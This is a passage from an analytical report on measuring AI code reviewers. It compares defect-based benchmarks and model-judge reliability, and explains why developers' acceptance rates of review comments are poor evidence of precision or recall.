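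A quiet setting can be wrong for a security team. Pereira and colleagues recommend the more thorough of their two reviewers for security-critical audits. With GPT-5.2, searching again for missed bugs raised recall from 27% to 33%. Their percentages imply that the extra search found about 10 more of the 174 known bugs and produced about 160 more useless comments. If each of those comments takes up 15 minutes, as a false alarm does in the refund example, the extra search is worthwhile only when missing a bug would do more harm than losing about four hours of work. A typical display error wouldn't do that much harm, but a leak of customer data easily could.

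The usual reply is that one product can have several thresholds. On GitHub, Codex reports only problems that it ranks P0 or P1, the most urgent levels, but a team can change which problems get those ranks. For example, it can write "Treat typos in docs as P1" in its AGENTS.md file. Codex follows the AGENTS.md file nearest to each changed file, so the payments code can have stricter rules than the rest of the repository. A developer can also request a one-off review for security regressions. These instructions mostly change which problems count as important, which is the cost-saved term in the formula. The team can't learn from them how often the reviewer is right about each kind of problem.

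Uber's reviewer, uReview, has separate assistants for different jobs, including one for security. A second prompt scores its confidence in each comment, and Uber varies the minimum score by assistant, programming language and category of comment, using developers' feedback and its own evaluations. A small team would struggle to copy this, because a few dozen comments are too few to estimate precision for each category.

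Google's experience suggests that settings for hiding warnings should be set per project, not per developer. When individual developers could hide warnings, some kept reintroducing problems that their teammates were trying to remove. Individual settings also concealed faults in the tools. Google's C++ checker had been producing useless results on files in another language, Objective-C, but the affected developers had hidden them. Google learned of the fault only after it removed the individual settings and developers complained.

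Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, commented directly on a developer's change only for categories of problem in which it was very reliable. It sent less certain alarms to a security engineer on call, who could block the change, and left the rest for security staff to examine in a scan of the whole code base. In six months, Zoncolan's checks on new changes stopped 211 severe problems and the full scan found another 122. This arrangement needs security engineers with time to read the alarms. Without them, a team has to show the uncertain findings to its developers or leave them unread.

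## Testing a reviewer against known defects

Measuring recall requires test cases with known defects, meaning defects that somebody has identified independently of the reviewer. For CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to plant them. Many later tests use real pull requests, whose bugs are more natural but aren't already listed, so somebody has to decide what a good review should have found.

Human reviewers' past comments are an obvious source of known defects, but they omit every bug the reviewers overlooked and include questions, thanks and matters of taste. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026; not the AACR-Bench team) sorted through 1,313 human comments from open-source projects and kept only the 595 that identified a specific problem a test could check.

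Human verdicts on a whole change are unstable too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have risen since the original merges, but a benchmark that treats one person's verdict as the truth will mark many reasonable reviews as wrong.

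### Four kinds of answer key

| Answer key | A review scores if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a human comment | Its wording resembles the comment | The same point in other words scores low |
| A model as judge | A language model decides that it makes the same point | Judges disagree, and their verdicts depend on the prompt |
| A test made from a human comment | A coding agent that follows the review produces code that passes | The test may demand one particular fix |
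| A defect known from a later fix | It points out the bug that somebody later had to repair | It covers only bugs that somebody noticed and traced |

A case from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots, shows why comparing review comments by similarity fails. A contributor changed a function that checks keyboard layouts, which should be lists of rows of buttons. The new code read `keyboard[0][0]`, the first item of the first row. A human reviewer objected that the code had not yet checked that the rows were sequences, so `check_keyboard_type([1])` would raise an exception. Codex wrote that malformed inputs such as `[]`, `[[]]` or `[1]` could raise errors when the function should return False.

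The two comments make the same point, and Codex adds two more inputs that would fail. But BLEU-4, which measures shared runs of up to four words, gave the pair 0 out of 100. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words in common, gave 7. A comparison of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, gave 55, which is too close to the middle to show whether the comments agree.

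A model acting as judge can recognise when two review comments describe the same problem in different words. Kumar used one for SWE-PRBench, a set of 350 pull requests that each had at least two substantive human comments and no more than 30% of comments written by AI tools. The judge, GPT-5.2, compared each comment from the model under test with the human comments. It labelled a comment "confirmed" if a human had raised the same problem, "plausible" if it was true of the code but no human had raised it, and "fabricated" if it was false or referred to code that the model had not been given.

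Kumar tested eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests, giving them only the diff and summary. DeepSeek V3 found the most defects, at 31%, closely followed by Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mistral Small found 26%, and Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found 21% to 22%. Kumar's abstract gives 15% as the low end of the range, but this matches no individual model's result. Between 19% and 42% of the models' comments were fabricated.

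No human took the same test. Kumar guesses that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the problems, based on older research on different people and code.

### c-CRAB: from a comment to a test

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues wanted an answer key that did not depend on a judge's opinion. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, turns each human comment into a short program that checks whether the problem still exists. They built it in four steps:

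1. GPT-5.2 discarded comments that didn't describe a specific, checkable problem, which left 595.
2. The team recreated the software environment of each pull request so that its code would run.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for each comment. The test had to fail on the code that the reviewer had criticised and pass on the code after the author had fixed it. The model had up to three attempts, and 481 comments survived.
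4. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, received the human comment but not the test, and tried to fix the code. The team kept the test only if the agent's version passed.

This left 234 tests for 184 pull requests. In the python-telegram-bot case, the test calls `check_keyboard_type([1])` and requires the answer False without an exception.

To score an AI reviewer, the team gives it the pull request and collects its comments. The same coding agent then revises the code in response to the comments, again without seeing the test, and the team runs the test on the revised code. Codex's comment about malformed keyboards led to a revision that passed, so Codex received credit for that case despite scoring 0 for similarity.

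Zhang and colleagues tested four reviewers, of which PR-Agent is open-source and the others are commercial:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect its text (192) | All 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

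At least one of the four succeeded on 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. The human comments score 100% only because the fourth step removed every comment that failed to produce a passing fix, so that figure doesn't measure how well people review code.

In the middle columns, Codex did as well as Claude Code on tests that run the code, with a quarter of the comments. Claude Code leads overall only because of tests that inspect the source text, which make up 82% of the benchmark. Some of these tests pass only if the code uses one particular solution.

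A developer working on PostHog, an analytics product, limited some column names to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but suggested either raising it to 400 to match a neighbouring field or documenting the restriction. It failed the test, which looked for the word `TextField` in the code. Zhang and colleagues consider this result correct because a higher limit leaves the underlying problem in place. But the human reviewer's reason was mistaken, and Claude Code had described the problem more accurately. The reviewer worried that three 60-character names would not fit, although the limit applied to each name separately.

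The pass rate also depends on the coding agent. The agent might notice a bug by itself while acting on an unrelated comment, and only a control run without any review would show how often that happens. A correct comment also fails if the agent implements it badly.

A tool can score low on c-CRAB and still write useful comments. Two people read 92 of the tools' comments, on six pull requests, and judged 84% useful. The tools wrote more than humans about unusual inputs and missing tests, and less about design, documentation and maintainability. For example, one human reviewer in the Lightning-AI project asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match the project's existing code, but an outsider would have little reason to object to either. So c-CRAB mostly measures whether a tool raises the same concerns as a project's own reviewers, which is narrower than whether it finds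 the bugs.

### CR-Bench-v2: from a bug back to its pull request

A bug that somebody later had to fix gives firmer evidence, because its existence doesn't depend on what a reviewer thought at the time. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the November revision of CR-Bench, uses such bugs, starting from SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can repair software. According to the research group Epoch AI, the test contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, each with the bug report that led to the fix.

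One of these bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a function that turns web addresses in a text into links and leaves any punctuation after the address outside the link. Web pages store some characters as codes, such as `&lt;` for `<`. The function calculated where to cut off the punctuation using the decoded text, but made the cut in the longer, coded text. The cut therefore fell in the wrong place, and stray letters such as "lt" appeared after the link. The eventual fix counts the punctuation marks and removes that many characters from the end.

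Pereira and colleagues turn a fix like this into a review task by tracing it back to the pull request that introduced the bug. They first use Claude Opus 4.5 to assess whether a more careful review could have prevented the bug. They then run `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file and when, to identify the changes that produced the faulty lines. GitHub's records show which pull request each change belonged to. If the lines came from more than one pull request, the team drops the case, because no single review could be expected to catch the bug. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short description of the bug from the original report and the fix. The AI reviewer receives the old pull request, and a judge checks whether any of the reviewer's comments describes that bug.

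This reduced the 500 fixes to 174 cases from 11 projects. A larger set, from the original SWE-bench, has 584.

The tracing can identify the wrong pull request. Suppose the shop's day-30 bug is two years old, and last month somebody renamed a variable on the same line. `git blame` would point to the renaming, so the reviewer would be tested on a pull request that did not introduce the bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in a similar way and had a model check whether the identified lines had introduced them. Only 736 of 1,168 cases passed. CR-Bench probably contains some of these errors too, although Pereira and colleagues report checking the 174 cases by hand.

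The benchmark has two measures. The Known-Defect Detection Rate (KDDR) is the share of cases in which at least one comment identifies the labelled bug:

KDDR = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_B) / B

B is the number of cases, and d is 1 for a case in which the reviewer found the bug and 0 otherwise. The Usefulness Rate is the share of comments that are worth having:

U = (H + S) / R

H is the number of comments that identify a labelled bug, S is the number of other valid suggestions, and R is the total number of comments. Suppose a reviewer writes 20 comments on four pull requests, each with one known bug. Two comments describe the same known bug, 13 make other valid points, and five are noise. KDDR is 1/4, or 25%, because finding the same bug twice counts once. The Usefulness Rate is 15/20, or 75%. These measures are not quite the same as recall and precision, because KDDR ignores any other defects in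 the code and the Usefulness Rate counts a style suggestion the same as a serious bug.

Pereira and colleagues tested four models, each reading the change once and then with a repeated search for missed bugs. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, through its GitHub app. The figures are averages over three judges:

| Reviewer | KDDR, one reading | KDDR, repeated search | Usefulness, one reading | Usefulness, repeated search |
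|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | – | 78.0% | – |

The best systems found about a third of the known bugs and did better on severe ones. With the repeated search, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the known bugs, about 14 of the 174, although the judges considered most of its comments useful. A team that tried it for a month and only read its comments could easily be satisfied, because the comments don't show which bugs it missed. Any measure based on developers' acceptance of comments has the same weakness.

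The repeated search raised both measures, which contradicts the first version of CR-Bench. The March version reported that the extra search lowered the usefulness of GPT-5.2's comments from 84% to 66%. The new version, with the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports a rise from 82% to 90%. The earlier estimate that a second search adds about 160 useless comments is therefore doubtful, and the true number may be far lower.

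### How much the judge matters

CR-Bench-v2 is also a good test of model judges, because three of them marked exactly the same comments. For GPT-5.2's single reading, Pereira and colleagues varied the judge's instructions as well:

| Judge | Instructions | KDDR | Usefulness Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Balanced | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strict | 25.9% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lenient | 27.0% | 44.0% |
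| GPT-5.4 | Balanced | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 24.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lenient | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Balanced | 29.3% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Strict | 21.8% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Lenient | 26.4% | 15.4% |

The detection rate stays between 22% and 31%, but the Usefulness Rate ranges from 15% to 99% for the same comments, and the "lenient" instructions often produce harsher marks than the others. The balanced instructions, which Pereira and colleagues use for their main results, tell the judge to choose "noise" only for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful. A Usefulness Rate therefore means little unless the judge and its instructions stay fixed, and even then it is useful only for comparing reviewers.

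Experts also found it difficult to classify the comments. Two software engineers and a technical director each sorted 60 of GPT-5.2's comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, classifying the same comments, matched the experts' majority verdict on 72%, but all three experts agreed with it on only 28%. Its typical mistake was to label a bug hit as a valid suggestion, which lowers the measured detection rate.

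Pereira and colleagues then ran a statistical test that leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the other two as well as that expert does. The test gives the model an allowance because people cost more. With an allowance of 0.1, the model couldn't replace any of the three experts. With 0.3, it could replace two, so the case for using this judge depends partly on it being cheaper than people.

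Judges are much more reliable when the question is only whether a comment describes a particular bug. Yang and colleagues asked three models that question and took the majority vote. On 40 reviews, the result agreed with human markers at a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kumar's judges also had to separate plausible comments from fabricated ones, and two of them agreed with each other at only 0.62. Testing with known defects still requires a judge, but it has the practical advantage that the judge's question is easier.

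### Scores of newer models

The models in these benchmarks are no longer the strongest. Yang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, provide the best recent scores, in a benchmark called CRBugBench. It has 1,000 cases from 98 open-source repositories in five languages. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. The other half contain escaped defects, which somebody discovered only afterwards. Each model worked as an agent in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, where it could search the repository and run code, and ranked its findings by severity. The table gives the share of cases in which the known bug was the model's first finding or among its first five:

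| Model | Caught before merge: first finding | Caught before merge: first five | Escaped: first finding | Escaped: first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 36.2% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 65.6% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 59.1% | 27.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.4% | 54.7% | 21.4% | 33.4% |

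Over both halves, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. GPT-5-mini found a third of the bugs here that had escaped review. With the repeated search, it also found about a third of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, all of which had escaped review. The comparison is rough because the tools and projects differ, but it suggests that models of the time typically found about a third of such bugs and that Claude Opus 5 would do considerably better on CR-Bench. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so even 71.9% is probably out of date.

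Part of the improvement comes from reporting more findings. Claude Opus 5 posts about six per review, compared with about two for Claude Opus 4.6. On bugs that humans caught before the merge, the newer model's first finding was right 48% of the time, compared with 45% for the older model. On escaped defects, the rate rose more, from 27% to 36%. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive list, it found 52.6% of the escaped defects in its first five findings, up from 46.6%, and the cost rose by about 10%. The standard instructions ask only for important findings, so the model had been leaving out some real bugs. CRBugBench does not measure false alarms, so it can't show whether developers would welcome the longer lists.

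Yang and colleagues also write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs and that humans with the best agent would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the benchmark's design, because they chose equal numbers of bugs that humans had caught and missed. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. The 64.2% is the informative figure, because the project's human reviewers had missed all of those bugs.

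Yang and colleagues also found that the six large frontier models opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs, commented on that file in 80% and identified the bug in 56%. Most failures therefore came from failing to understand code that the model had already read. In a case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated that it behaved as intended.

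### What a score supports

A reviewer's benchmark score may not hold for code unlike the code in the benchmark. CR-Bench-v2 contains only open-source Python, and 63 of its 174 cases come from Django. Yang and colleagues tested how well such results carry over by adding 800 cases from two very large repositories at one company. Scores fell by up to 25.5%. In the company's code, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% on GitHub, but this difference accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. The rest could come from unfamiliar business rules or from the models having seen much of the public code in training.

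A particular concern with CR-Bench is that models may have seen its material in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the bug report for some of the tasks. Such recall would help a reviewer less than it helps a model asked to write the fix, because the reviewer sees only the older pull request and has to connect it with a bug reported later. Any advantage would still make the scores too high.

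The filter on CR-Bench's cases could bias the scores either way. Pereira and colleagues intend it to remove bugs that a reviewer couldn't infer from the change. If it works, the score overstates how many of a team's escaped defects the reviewer would have caught, since many of those defects depend on other files or an unwritten policy. But the filtering model is instructed mainly to judge whether an earlier change might have introduced the bug, not whether the bug is visible in that change. Some of the remaining bugs may therefore be impossible to find from the diff, which was all the four models received.

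Another limit is that each case has only one labelled defect, so a reviewer that misses it but finds a worse one gets no credit in the detection rate. Bugs that users ran into and reported are also overrepresented among the labelled defects, and bugs that are still undiscovered are missing.

Most of these benchmarks also stop after a single review, whereas a real pull request often goes through several. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces MCR-Bench, whose cases average 3.8 rounds. The reviewers being tested must track which defects are new, which the author has resolved and which have come back.

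Even with these limits, tests on known defects give good evidence that a reviewer misses a lot. If it overlooks a third of the bugs in public projects, a team has no reason to assume that it finds nearly everything in private code. Comparisons between tools are also fairly reliable when the same judge marks the same cases. A low detection rate is a reason not to let a clean review replace other checks. It doesn't quite support the conclusion of Pereira and colleagues, who argue that AI reviewers should not gate merges because they catch only a third of the bugs. A gate that blocks the merge when the reviewer reports a serious bug can still be worthwhile if it raises few false alarms, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

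Yang and colleagues recommend that a team build a benchmark from its own history, which avoids the mismatch between public code and the team's code. The shop would start from the fix that changed "less than 30" to "30 or less", trace the faulty line to the pull request that introduced it, and restore the repository to that point, deleting all later history so that the reviewer can't look up the fix. It would then check whether the boundary error appears among the reviewer's first few findings. CR-Bench kept about one in three of the fixes it started from, so a team with 60 well-documented fixes might get 20 cases, which is enough to identify a reviewer that finds almost nothing but too few to choose between two good ones.

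## What developers' acceptance of comments does and does not show

Building a benchmark takes work, but any team that uses an AI reviewer already has a record of what its developers did with the comments. Companies that make reviewers publish figures from such records, and the figures suggest an argument for trusting the tools:

1. Developers accept most of the reviewer's comments.
2. Developers know their own code and rarely accept a wrong comment.
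3. Most of the comments are therefore correct.
4. A team can therefore trust the reviewer.

The first step may be true or false, depending on what "accept" means. The last step doesn't follow even if the earlier steps are true, because a reviewer whose comments are all correct may still miss most of the defects.

### Four meanings of acceptance

A developer can mark a comment as incorrect, react to it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, close its discussion thread, or change the code. Suppose a reviewer posts 1,000 comments, of which 700 are correct and 300 are wrong. In this invented case, the same developers produce four very different figures:

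| Measure | What the developers did | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marked incorrect | Marked 8 comments as incorrect | 0.8% |
| Positive reaction | Reacted to 60 comments, 50 times with a thumbs-up | 83% |
| Thread closed | Closed 730 threads, 200 of them without changing the code | 73% |
| Code changed | Changed the code after 530 comments, 30 of them wrong | 53% |

None of the four figures shows that the tool is wrong 30% of the time. The figures also differ in how they count comments that everyone ignores. An ignored comment improves the tool's result when a company reports how few comments developers marked incorrect. It is left out of the share of positive reactions, and it lowers the result when the measure is closed threads or changed code.

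### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect, and takes this as a sign that they largely agree with the tool. It does not report how many findings they rated. If they rated every finding, almost all of them would be correct. If they rated only 4% of findings and marked 1% of all findings incorrect, a quarter of the rated findings would be wrong.

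Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 45% said that, at least half the time, pull request authors did not engage with the AI comments they received.

Anthropic also reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before Code Review. This figure measures how common such comments are, not how many are correct. A tool that posted a plausible but wrong comment on every pull request could raise it to 100%. The same announcement gives a more persuasive example, in which Code Review warned that a one-line change, of a kind that normally gets quick approval, would break a service's authentication. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.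 This case shows that the tool can find a serious bug that people would miss, but not how often it does.

At OpenAI, according to Trębacz and colleagues, pull request authors respond to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments with a code change, often with help from Codex. The rate is somewhat lower when Codex wrote the pull request. Changing code takes more effort than clicking a button, so the rate is good evidence that the comments are often worth reading. But it isn't an estimate of precision, because authors may leave the code alone when a comment is wrong, when it is right but trivial, or when they plan to deal with it later, and some of their changes may follow wrong comments.

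Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive. They don't say how many reactions there were, so the figure could come from a small and unusually enthusiastic minority. Their most relevant observation is that fewer merged pull requests have later needed a bug fix. That concerns what happened to the code, but they give no figures or comparison group, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the effect is or whether the reviewer caused it.

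### What developers said to CodeRabbit

Data from public repositories look much worse. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments to which a developer had replied, from 239 projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. They gave these reasons for rejecting them:

| Reason | Share of rejections | Example |
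|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% | CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in loading pages, but the server already controlled when to stop |
| Deliberate trade-off | 23.7% | It asked for error handling in a prototype |
| Developer's preference | 18.3% | It offered to condense a readable list of test checks into a loop |
| Outside the pull request's purpose | 10.0% | It raised a styling problem during a reorganisation of one component |
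| Already dealt with | 4.7% | It pointed out a problem for which the team already had a ticket |

So more than half of the rejected comments were not false alarms. False alarms made up 24% of all comments with replies, which means precision would be about 76% if the developers were always right. But developers sometimes reject correct comments, as Trębacz found she had done with comments on her own code.

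The 56.3% also can't be taken as the acceptance rate for all of CodeRabbit's comments, because developers replied to only 9% of the 332,693 comments it posted in these projects. Developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to explain why. The true acceptance rate would be 3% if developers accepted none of the comments they didn't answer, and 94% if they accepted all of them.

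The labelling probably raises the rejection rate further. Lin and colleagues labelled 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest. They instructed the model to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the comment or addressed a colleague by name. A developer who asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment was therefore counted as rejecting it.

### Closed threads in public Python projects

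Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used a different measure. They took 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 public Python repositories and checked whether anyone had marked the thread as resolved on GitHub:

| Reviewer | Comments | Threads closed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

A developer can close a thread after fixing the problem, after deciding not to fix it, or after concluding that the comment is wrong. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) added a menu to Copilot's comments with these three reasons, labelled "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". Cynthia and colleagues collected their data before the menu existed, so their rates count all three together.

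An open thread is also an unclear sign of whether developers accepted a comment. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in open threads. Developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them, often with a reply such as "Fixed" or "Done". They defended a deliberate design decision in another 112 and said the suggestion was incorrect in 67. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 open threads had received a reply.

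The closure rate also depends on how easy a comment is to act on. By a slightly broader measure that includes some explicit acceptances, developers accepted 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those without one. The rate was highest, at 83.7%, for a small group of comments that gave no explanation. Nearly all of these concerned documentation, layout or names, where a request often needs none. A company could therefore raise its reviewer's acceptance rate by having it post more easy, unimportant comments.

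### Why a code change may not be a repair

Suppose an AI reviewer correctly comments that the line `if days_since_delivery < 30` in the refund function gives customers nothing on day 30. The author changes the line to `if days_since_delivery < window`, which clears the linter's warning about the unused variable `window`, and closes the thread. By both measures, the author has accepted the comment, but `window` is 30, so customers on day 30 still get nothing.

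Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a longer example. A function called `parse_quantity` should reject zero and all negative numbers, and a reviewer points out that it accepts -3. The author then makes four changes:

| Change | Commented line differs from the original? | Function rejects -3? | Problem repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformats the code | Yes | No | No |
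| Rejects negative numbers but not zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves the check to a helper function that also rejects zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits the helper, which then accepts zero again | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who checks only whether the line changed would consider the problem fixed after the reformatting. A test of the reviewer's own example would pass from the second change onwards. Neither method would show that the third change completed the repair and the fourth undid it. The fourth change may come weeks later, in another file, when nobody is thinking about the original comment.

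To compare ways of checking repairs, Alenezi built 441 artificial histories of this kind from twelve small programs. The rule "the line changed, so the problem is gone" was wrong for 72.9% of the versions that still had the problem. (The match with Copilot's closure rate is a coincidence.) Running the reviewer's example on each new version reduced this to 37%, and running three different tests reduced it to 11%. These results show that a good set of tests, run again after later changes, is much better evidence of a repair than a closed thread. They don't show how often incomplete fixes and later mistakes occur in real projects, because Alenezi wrote them deliberately.

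Sometimes the tool, not a person, marks a comment as addressed. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its code review service, a new review closes an earlier thread if it finds that the author has fixed the issue. The "Feedback" section of the customer's dashboard counts these closures. A model that was wrong about the problem the first time might also be wrong about the fix.

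One code change can also count several times. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studied Kleene, an AI reviewer at the Japanese company GA technologies that draws on rules extracted from colleagues' past review comments. The records linked 190 comments based on these rules to a code change. For 58 of them, the records also linked a change to another comment on the same line in the same session. Only 139 of the 190 came from sessions in which a developer decided what to do. The other 51 came from an automatic mode in which Kleene makes the repairs itself.

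A change that does exactly what a comment asked for may still make the code worse. One developer told Newman and colleagues in an interview that some AI comments looked plausible but made no sense, and that developers followed them and introduced problems. This is direct evidence against the assumption that developers rarely accept wrong comments, though one interview can't show how often they do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that adopted suggestions from AI reviewers added more code and more complexity than adopted suggestions from people. Some of that may be worthwhile, since handling an extra error takes extra code, but an acceptance rate doesn't distinguish useful additions from unnecessary ones.

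### Comments that nobody made

Even a perfect measure of repair would cover only the problems that the reviewer mentioned, and developers can't rate comments that were never posted. Two reviewers could each post ten comments, all correct and all leading to proper repairs, one on code with 12 defects and the other on code with 100. Both would have an acceptance rate of 100%, but the first would have found 83% of the defects and the second 10%. Gemini Code Assist had a similar result to the second reviewer in the test by Pereira and colleagues, where 78.0% of its comments were useful but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

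A review that finds nothing has no comments to accept or reject, so it doesn't count toward an acceptance rate. At Anthropic, 69% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines get no findings. The acceptance rate therefore leaves out most reviews of small changes, and developers may be most inclined to merge those changes without looking further. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

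Developers notice some of what the tools miss. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. That is a rough impression, and it can include only problems that somebody eventually noticed.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Side by side, the figures look like a league table:

| Reviewer and setting | Comments counted | What counts as success | Rate |
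|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review at Anthropic | All findings | Nobody marks it incorrect | Over 99% |
| Codex, reactions | Comments with a reaction | The reaction is positive | Over 80% |
| Copilot in public Python projects | All comments | Somebody closes the thread | 72.9% |
| Codex in public Python projects | All comments | Somebody closes the thread | 54.8% |
| Codex at OpenAI | All comments | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
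| CodeRabbit in public projects | Comments with a reply | The reply accepts the comment | 36.4% |

But CodeRabbit would move from the bottom to near the top under Anthropic's definition, without any change in the tool or in developers' behaviour. In the data of Lin and colleagues, developers called 7,570 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments (2.3%) false alarms, so by that count nearly 98% were not marked incorrect.

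Codex's two similar rates, 52.7% and 54.8%, don't confirm each other either. One counts code changes by OpenAI's employees, who can ask the colleagues who develop Codex about it. The other counts closed threads in public projects, whatever the reason they were closed.

The comparison between Copilot and Codex in public projects looks fairer because it uses the same measure for both, but the two tools make different kinds of comments. Functional defects, where the code does the wrong thing or fails to do something it should, account for 89% of Codex's closed threads and only 18% of Copilot's. Copilot comments much more on documentation and alternative ways of writing the code. In the data of Cynthia and colleagues, developers accepted about 67% of comments on how code behaves and 74% of comments on its style and structure, so the difference in comment types explains some of Copilot's lead,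 but not most of it. The rest may come from the quality of the comments, how each tool fits into GitHub, or the habits of the projects that chose it. Some teams, for instance, require developers to close every thread before a merge. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigned the tools to similar pull requests in the same projects.

### Where acceptance data help

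Within one team, acceptance data are useful for finding unhelpful comments. If developers reject nearly all comments of one kind, the team should read a sample of them and probably switch that kind off, as Google did with unpopular static checks. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes how thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks similarly helped the company identify problems with Copilot's reviewer.

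Automatic filtering is harder. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, and the best scored 76% on F1, which combines precision and recall. If that score refers to the rejected comments, predicting that developers would reject every comment would score 72% on the same data, so the models would give a team little help in deciding which comments to hide.

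Acceptance rates can also help compare two versions of a tool if the team, the kind of work and the definition of acceptance stay the same. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that its developers tried for a week on two production lines. On one line, the acceptance rate was 84% for comments on C and C++ code and 71% for Java. Based on the reported improvements, the previous tool's rates were about 49% and 39%. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance if there were enough comments, but the work may have differed from one week to the next. Running both versions over the same period on randomly chosen pull requests would remove that doubt. The team should also compare how many comments each version makes and on what, because a new version can raise its acceptance rate by leaving out difficult findings.

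Developers' replies to the comments they reject may be the most valuable part of the record. In the CodeRabbit study, 42% of rejections concerned valid suggestions that conflicted with a deliberate trade-off or a developer's preference. The same objection from several developers suggests that the tool's instructions are missing a rule, such as "we don't add error handling to prototypes", which the team can add to its REVIEW.md or AGENTS.md file.

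Asada and colleagues tested how this kind of knowledge affects a model's reviews by giving it 20 code changes, ten of which contained a problem covered by one of the team's rules. The model fully identified three of the ten problems without help, eight when it could read the original discussion between colleagues, and all ten when it had the extracted rule. But it also tended to overapply what it had read. In another five cases, an exception to the rule meant that no change was needed. The model wrongly asked for one in one of these cases without help, in four with the original discussion and in two with the rule. With so few cases, these differences are only suggestive.

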